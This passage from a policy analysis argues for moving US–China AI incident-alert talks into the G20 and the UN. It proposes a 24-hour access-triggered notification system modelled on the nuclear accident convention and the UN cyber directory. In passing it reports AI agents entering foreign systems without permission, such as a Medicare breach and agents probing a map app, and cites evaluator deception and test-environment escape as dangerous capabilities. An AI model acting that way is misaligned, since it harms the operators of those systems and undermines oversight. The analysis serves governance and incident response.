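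Washington does something similar with different partners. Four days before the Shenzhen summit, it signed the Pax Silica declaration with nine other states, and one of the coalition's five proposed working groups is on AI security and resilience. China works more widely through the UN and with developing countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source models. Each government already combines private talks with a wider forum it is comfortable in.

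Nobody carries results from one track to the other, so American and Chinese specialists might define a serious incident one way and a UN group another, leaving a developer unsure whom to warn. Two tracks also let a government praise inclusion in public while it settles everything important in private. China's approach would be more convincing if Beijing named one result of its talks with Washington that it intends to take to the UN.

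### Having no global rules

At APEC, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and told the other leaders that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. American officials worry that weak texts drift towards binding rules. They have some reason to worry about the G20 because, as Stan points out, national regulators cite its language when they act at home, and an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech.

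That worry hardly applies to a duty to warn, since Trump's own administration wants to exchange warnings with China, its main rival. The United States is also exposed to accidents abroad. The chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk is the most immediate threat to financial stability, and American banks deal with foreign banks every day. If Trump does not change his mind, anything that looks like a global rule on development will have to wait until at least January 2029, when his term ends, though warnings and voluntary statements need not wait that long.

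### Starting small and admitting others later

Political scientists have a more general argument for starting with few members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, tried to explain why many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want. In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want, and members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them. Admitting reluctant states therefore leads to a policy with less cooperation. A small group of willing states can avoid this by agreeing to cooperate closely first and admitting others as they become more willing.

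Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the model with eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they adopt the policy the sixth state prefers. If only the five most cooperative join, they adopt the policy the third state prefers, which is considerably deeper.

### Illustration: five states that want different depths

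Suppose five states, A to E, prefer agreements of depth 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. Every member must accept the same depth, and each state refuses anything deeper than it prefers. All five can then agree only on a depth of 1, while A and B alone can agree on 8.

| Members | Deepest level they all accept | Depth × number of members |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 8 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 18 |
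| A to D | 3 | 12 |
| All five | 1 | 5 |

If every state matters equally, the group of three achieves the most in total, so the smallest group isn't always the best, even under the model's assumptions. But A and B do better alone if they matter much more than the other states. For example, if they held 90% of the world's computing power and C held 5%, they would achieve 7.2 alone (0.90 × 8) and 5.7 with C (0.95 × 6).

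Now suppose A and B start at 8, and C later finds the agreement less burdensome than it feared. C can join at 8 without making anyone do less. If C had been a founder, all three would have settled on 6, and raising the level would have required C's consent, so the model supports waiting to include C.

Pax Silica has grown roughly this way. The United States launched it in December 2025 with five partners, and nine signed the new declaration in November 2026. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

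### When members can have different duties

Gilligan traces the trade-off between many members and deep cooperation to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Many agreements don't require that. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let American, Japanese and Canadian levels of ozone-depleting substances differ. If each of the five states in the illustration adopted its preferred depth, the total would be 10 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 28, more than any group in the table achieves. E's low level would not reduce anyone else's.

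For problems of this kind, Gilligan recommends inviting many states from the start. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies at the time. Its core members kept no state out for being too protectionist, and India, which was very protectionist, joined in 1948.

Incident alerts fit his argument well. The United States and China could accept a duty to report incidents, while Belize might only have to staff a contact point that answers at night. Belize's lighter duty would not slow an American warning. A rule on releasing open-weight models fits less well, because it needs a similar standard wherever capable developers work.

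A large group that starts well may still find it harder to deepen its cooperation later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* examines this possibility in the world trade system, where members decide by consensus. An AI text that needed all 21 G20 members to approve every update would carry the same risk.

### Whether the founders are the most willing

The case for a small start assumes that the founding states are the ones that want the most cooperation. But the United States and China are in these talks mainly because their companies build the most capable models. Suppose they are D and E in the illustration, with preferred depths of 3 and 1. An agreement between them would then have a depth of 1, the same as an agreement among all five, so excluding A, B and C would gain nothing.

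A, B and C could agree on 6 without D and E. But if most frontier developers were in D and E, the agreement would apply to those developers only when they wanted to sell in A, B or C. Australia's planned AI law will work partly this way. A coalition of willing states can therefore protect its own markets and try out a reporting form, but it can't easily restrict a test inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

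Willingness also varies with the subject. Washington and Beijing may want a hotline for warnings more than any other states do, because each could mistake a stray AI agent for an attack by the other. They also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI systems from criminals, as the superpowers once did in keeping nuclear weapons from other states. They are probably among the least willing to agree on the pace of development, since each hopes to win the race. The model therefore supports starting with two states more strongly for warnings and misuse than for pace.

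### AI's pace and the forums' pace

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time for task length in general at roughly four months.

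If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles three times in one yearly G20 cycle, growing by a factor of 8. Models that managed four-hour tasks when the sherpas first met would manage 32-hour tasks a year later. METR's estimate of 89 days would instead give a factor of about 17, and the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025 would give about 3.

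These figures have serious limits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confirm the 32 hours in the example. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, unlike much of what people do in a job. The figures also describe tasks that a model fails half the time. Being able to do tasks eight times longer doesn't make a model eight times more dangerous.

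Still, the comparison is a reason to write texts around procedures, because a rule about which office a government must call, and within how many hours, goes out of date much more slowly than a definition of dangerous models.

The comparison does not show that two-state talks are faster. The United States and China let 28 months pass between their Geneva meeting and their next official AI exchange in September 2026, long enough for seven doublings at the same rate. The objection that the G20 is too slow applies equally to building trust gradually. Rapid progress also does not justify accepting any text quickly, because a hurried definition of an incident could miss the next kind of incident.

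### Five tests of readiness

These arguments suggest five tests for whether a subject is ready to leave the two-state talks.

- Is there a text or procedure that others can adopt? Without one, they can only debate a headline.
- Does the harm, or the capability that causes it, extend beyond the two countries? If not, other states have little to protect or contribute.
- Can governments take part without revealing secrets? If they can't, they will say little in a larger group.
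- Is a chair willing to take it on? A host or sponsor has to put the subject on an agenda and keep it there.
- Would the two-state channel survive failure? A public quarrel in a large forum should not cost Washington and Beijing their only means of warning each other.

These tests are for endorsement, admission and handing a matter to an institution. Informing other states needs neither a chair nor an agreed text.

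### The tests applied in December 2026

| Subject | Text or procedure | Harm or capability elsewhere | Possible without secrets | Willing chair | Channel would survive failure | Ready to widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | None published | Yes, as in Australia | Yes, with brief warnings | Britain, probably | Doubtful | Inform others now, seek endorsement in 2027 |
| Testing methods | Published tests, but no US–China text | Yes, including British expertise | Only for published models | The network of testing institutes, possibly | Doubtful | A joint test of a published model |
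| Release of open-weight models | None | Some, in France and the Emirates | Mostly | None yet | Doubtful | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | The 2024 sentence | Yes, seven other nuclear-armed states | Yes, for a principle | The United States or Britain, if Trump agrees | Probably | Nearly |
| Human control of major military operations | Only spoken accounts | Yes | For a principle, but not for checks | None yet | Doubtful | No |
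| Limits on pace | None | Yes, in the chip supply chain | No | None | No such talks exist | No |

The sentence on nuclear weapons comes closest to passing every test. Its text is public, and each government can follow it whatever the other does. If a G20 proposal failed, Washington and Beijing would suffer little more than brief embarrassment. But Trump has not reaffirmed the sentence, and he and Xi missed a convenient occasion to do so in Shenzhen, where they and Putin agreed on and issued a written "Declaration of Peace". A Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, lists the declaration's four subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform, so AI was not among them.

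The case for wider membership is strongest for incident alerts, but they lack a procedure. Britain seems willing to chair, and Burnham calls it an "honest broker" because of its ties with the United States, China and the EU. China may be less sure, since Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration, to which China objected. The signature need not disqualify Britain, because China attended its Bletchley summit in 2023, but British officials would be wise to ask China before they announce a plan.

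The two-state channel has shown some resilience. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen despite new chip restrictions and a spying scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Yet analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to further American restrictions with its own, and one of them thinks Trump has less room to keep his promises since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but an incident channel should also work under other leaders.

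### Events that would change the answer

An official account of a second round of AI talks would help most, especially if it set a date for the third round and named the offices at each end of the channel. Sheehan said that a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents would be good outcomes of the November talks, and Chan thought both were feasible. If the talks produced both, a draft on alerts could go to other governments early in 2027. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would make the same step possible for military operations. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if new tariffs followed, the case for protecting the channel from a public dispute would be stronger.

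The technology race could also change governments' positions. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. That lead may be shrinking. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. If Trump came to believe China had caught up, he might end the dialogue or become more interested in shared limits. If a third country developed a frontier model, its government would have to join any rule on releases.

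A serious incident would change the timetable more abruptly, and its effect would depend on which country was harmed. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in Brazil, nobody could still argue that alerts concern only two states, and several governments would offer to host talks. They would then have to write an agreement under pressure, without an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helped states do this after Chernobyl. Having a draft ready would make that easier.

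If the agent instead reached a Chinese power grid, Washington and Beijing would need to talk privately first, because other governments could do little in the early hours except add confusion. A warning that Beijing received and believed would be the best evidence yet that the channel works. If Beijing took the intrusion for an attack and stopped answering, the channel would have failed, and outside help would become more useful. A government that both sides still spoke to, or independent experts such as those on the UN's Scientific Panel, might then be the only ones who could establish what had happened in a way both sides would accept.

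## How to carry out the move, and how it fails

There is still no procedure for AI incident alerts that other states could adopt, but one could borrow from two existing systems. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents.

### The nuclear accident convention

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Experts drafted it in about four weeks that summer, drawing on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued in 1985. Only three states had to accept the convention before it took effect, so it was in force by 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

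The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to give notice if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. This duty covers accidents at the state's own facilities and at private companies under its jurisdiction. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send further details, such as the suspected cause, the size of the release, the weather and any measurements. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members. Each party must have a contact point available at all times.

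States may also report accidents that the duty does not cover, and the five main nuclear powers have said they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

The convention's main weakness is that each government judges for itself whether an accident meets the threshold. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident, and no country gave notice. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the release may have fallen below the threshold.

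### The UN directory of cyber contacts

The UN's directory of officials to contact in a cyber crisis took eleven years to go from proposal to launch. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) describes how the idea developed. UN experts first suggested in 2013 that states name such contacts. A working group of UN member states agreed in August 2022 to create a directory and settled its rules a year later. The UN invited nominations in January 2024 and launched the directory four months later, on 9 May, with contacts from 92 states. More than 120 states had joined by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

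States can list both diplomatic and technical contacts in the directory. The UN's disarmament office tests it by emailing every contact and asking for a reply within 24 hours. The office ran the first of these "ping tests" in June 2024 and helped organise a simulation exercise in March 2025.

Dominioni thinks the working group succeeded partly because it agreed on the directory first and added to it later. Tests and exercises gained support once delegations discussed them as ways to make the directory work. More intrusive ideas failed, including mandatory message templates, disclosure of cyber capabilities and a council to decide who was behind an attack.

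Answering a test email is much easier than sending bad news to a rival. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Argentina said governments also need to trust the directory enough to use it. Vanuatu said the same few officials often had to run several such channels at once, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Both problems would affect AI alerts too.

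### The threshold for an AI alert

Most of the nuclear terms would work for AI with small changes, but the threshold would not. Radioactive material usually reaches neighbouring countries first, and instruments abroad can detect it. An AI agent can enter a server on another continent, damage nothing and go unnoticed for weeks, as in the Medicare case, and no unit measures how serious such an intrusion is.

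Governments could choose among three triggers. A harm trigger, such as a hospital shutdown, would miss the Medicare breach and often come too late. A capability trigger would require an alert when a model shows a dangerous ability during testing. The Indian Express reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance for developers, lists two examples: deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments. But such an alert would reveal what an unreleased model can do, and most governments could do little with the information.

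The best starting point is an access trigger, under which a government would send an alert when an AI agent enters a non-public system abroad without permission. Engineers can usually confirm such an entry from logs, though some cases will be borderline. In October 2026 investigators reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The app's home government should receive an alert if the agents got past a login, but would not need one if they only read public pages.

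The amount of harm can then determine how widely each alert is sent. Suppose developers confirm 40 such intrusions a year, each affecting two states. Sending every alert to all 193 UN members would mean 7,720 messages. If only two alerts were serious enough to send to every member, and the other 38 went only to the states affected, the total would fall to 462. Officials in a small state are more likely to read the alerts if they receive only a few.

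The system should exclude deliberate attacks, because a government is unlikely to give notice of its own attack and states can already use the cyber directory to ask about one. VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

| Term | Nuclear convention | Cyber directory | Possible AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
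| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | None fixed | An AI agent enters a non-public system abroad without permission |
| Recipients | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | Whichever contact the sender chooses | Affected states, and all members in serious cases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None, though test emails allow 24 hours | 24 hours after the government learns of it |
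| Contents | What, when and where, then eight kinds of data | The sender decides | Time, system affected, whether the agent has stopped, whom to call |
| Follow-up questions | Prompt answers, as far as practicable | Voluntary | An answer within 24 hours |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary at first |

States should be able to ask questions even if they have received no alert. A government that finds an unexplained agent on its network could then ask Washington or Beijing whether it came from one of their companies. This would help when the developer has not noticed the problem or its government is keeping quiet.

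Suppose an American developer confirms at noon on Monday that its agent entered a Kenyan hospital's booking system. If companies also had 24 hours to report, the developer would have to tell Washington by noon on Tuesday, and Washington would have to tell Nairobi by noon on Wednesday. The developer would send technical details only to the hospital and Kenya's incident response team. If the agent were still running or had spread to several countries, every member would receive a two-line notice. Under these deadlines, Australia would have heard of the Medicare breach by about 14 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email.

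### Illustration: a timetable for 2027 and 2028

The dates below are invented, except for the Global Dialogue meeting in May 2027.

| Date | Step | Needed before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | The US and China settle a one-page text, and Britain receives an outline for the G20 | An agreed trigger, deadline and office on each side |
| From March 2027 | The two governments test their own channel monthly and keep it open throughout | Two successful tests in a row |
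| March–April 2027 | Two or more sponsors from outside both camps take on the text | Public support from each sponsor |
| April–June 2027 | The sponsors brief allies and developing countries, including at the Global Dialogue in May | A list of the changes they want |
| June–September 2027 | A technical host runs a trial with about 15 states | Replies from all of them within 24 hours |
| September–December 2027 | G20 ministers adopt the text and leaders endorse it | A UN draft with the same definitions |
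| January–March 2028 | The General Assembly opens the system to every state | A resolution and money for the host |
| April–December 2028 | States nominate contacts, the host launches the system, and members hold an exercise | – |

Alerts also depend on domestic reporting rules. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House's new "Super Intelligence Force" is designing reporting mechanisms but is not a regulator. If it is not ready by March, written promises from the main American developers would be enough for a trial.

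The original channel should keep its own staff and carry the most sensitive messages, so that the two governments can still reach each other if the wider system fails. The nuclear convention likewise allows its parties to make separate arrangements.

Singapore would be a capable sponsor. Its UN ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired the working group that created the cyber directory, and the country co-hosted an Asian consultation on military AI in 2024, as Harjani (2024) notes. But Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, so Beijing may not consider it neutral. Brazil, a G20 member with close ties to China through the BRICS group, could balance Singapore.

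Allies and developing countries should see the same draft at about the same time, while they can still change it. Many will ask for training, and some will need help with staffing. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time officials, allowing for holidays and illness. A small state could instead use an emergency desk it already runs. Tonga told the UN meeting in July that it got help quickly after a cyberattack on its health system because it already knew its partners.

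The UN's disarmament office would be the quickest technical host because it already runs the cyber directory. Member states could add an AI contact to their existing entries and send alerts directly to each other, so a night-time relay desk could be added later. The risk is that the politics of the UN's permanent forum on cyber security would affect the AI contact system. The forum's consensus rule gives any state an effective veto, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. States also raised an unprecedented number of objections to companies and other non-state participants before the forum's July session, according to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). Exercises without AI developers would be unrealistic because the developers hold the logs. A separate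 AI list under its own General Assembly resolution would avoid both problems, and the International Telecommunication Union could help with exercises, as it did in 2025.

G20 endorsement is useful but not essential. If one member blocked it, the sponsors could take the same text straight to the General Assembly.

### The objection that alerts would leak

Alerts can reveal unrepaired flaws, weaknesses in a company's model, or how a government found an intrusion. Secrets would also be hard to keep in a system with 193 members. Paul Triolo told VOA that how long even the two-state channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

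The best reply is to put very little in the alert. Governments can leave out technical details, on the assumption that anything sent to every member will become public. They can also withhold the victim's name until the flaw is fixed. The nuclear convention lets states mark information as confidential, but a promise of confidentiality gives less protection than leaving the information out.

Even a two-line notice might prompt criminals to look for the flaw, so the affected state should normally decide when other members hear about it, unless the agent is still spreading. The embarrassment of reporting an incident is harder to avoid. Kyle Chan told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that after a major incident Beijing would close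 itself off, as it did with COVID-19. Stating that an alert is not an admission of fault would help a little. But a government determined to hide an incident will probably do so, and other states would then have to monitor for incidents themselves and ask questions.

### A text with no duties left

Drafters can weaken a text until a government could sign it without changing anything. The warning signs are missing deadlines and offices, and verbs such as "encourage". The undefined guardrails from the Shenzhen summit are an example.

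The sponsors can check each draft by applying it to the Medicare breach and asking who would have had to call whom, and by when. If the draft would not have required anyone to call, they should stop and restore that duty. They can concede a lot elsewhere. Membership can be voluntary, and states can use their own message format, since the cyber talks showed that many dislike compulsory ones. But the trigger, deadline and contact point should stay the same for everyone who joins.

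### Linkage to chip export controls

Either government could use the channel as leverage in the dispute over chips. China set a precedent in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A missed test or a postponed meeting soon after a new export rule would be the sign that the same was happening with AI.

The sponsors may have their own grievances. The US rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore or Brazil might ask Washington for easier licences in return for sponsoring the text.

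China is also tightening its controls. In October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of restricted exports, and immediately required companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A cautious Chinese developer might be unsure whether it is allowed to tell a foreign hospital how its agent got into the hospital's systems.

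The remedy is to keep chips out of the text and say explicitly that a safety warning is not a technology export. The officials who run the channel day to day should also work outside the trade talks, although Bessent and He lead on both subjects. They could then keep testing the channel during a tariff dispute.

### Rival texts in rival forums

The first sign of conflicting incident definitions is usually two groups of sponsors circulating separate drafts in the same season. The UN had this problem with cyber security, where a small expert group and a working group open to all states ran in parallel until 2021. States have since moved the subject into a single permanent forum (Digital Watch, *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*, 2026). They still disagree about whether they need binding rules.

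For AI alerts, the sponsors should use the same definition of an incident, word for word, in the G20 and UN texts. They should also offer it to Russia and the other states that wrote the AI draft now before the Assembly, and to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Other bodies can then add their own programmes without changing that definition.

### A host that excludes a member

A G20 host can leave out a government it dislikes, as the United States did with South Africa. The warning signs are a government missing from the guest list, or wording that limits a text to the members present. To prevent this, the text should let any state join by giving the UN the name of a contact, without an invitation from the host. The sponsors should also brief the excluded government and include it in the trial.

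This would still leave out Taiwan, but incident response teams could warn each other directly about technical flaws without first settling Taiwan's status.

States that send notifications can also exclude countries. China notified several countries before a missile test over the Pacific in 2026. A month later, the United States and forty other countries issued a joint statement on notifying others of such launches, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A notification system for AI should therefore notify any affected state automatically, whatever its relations with the sender.

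### Delegations that do not match

At Geneva in May 2024, two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as Geopolitechs reports. His delegation also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), so the mismatch was mainly in who led each side. Before the meeting, an American official described the aim as an exchange on technical risks, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Yang's department manages relations with Washington, so it was natural for the Chinese side to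 complain about American restrictions.

The delegations' leaders match better in 2026, but Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither runs an office that can analyse a stray agent's logs. Finding suitable technical counterparts is harder. The American testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's, and China divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, Lee and Hedlin write. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the foreign testing institutes, does not appear to be set up to test models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Its experts could help write definitions, but the alerts would have to go to a government office with authority over companies.

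The two sides can spot a mismatch between their delegations by exchanging names and job descriptions a few weeks before a meeting. If one side plans to send engineers and the other diplomats, they should postpone the technical session until both can send people who do the same work. The text should name the office at each end of the channel, so that a reshuffle on one side does not leave the other calling someone who can't act.
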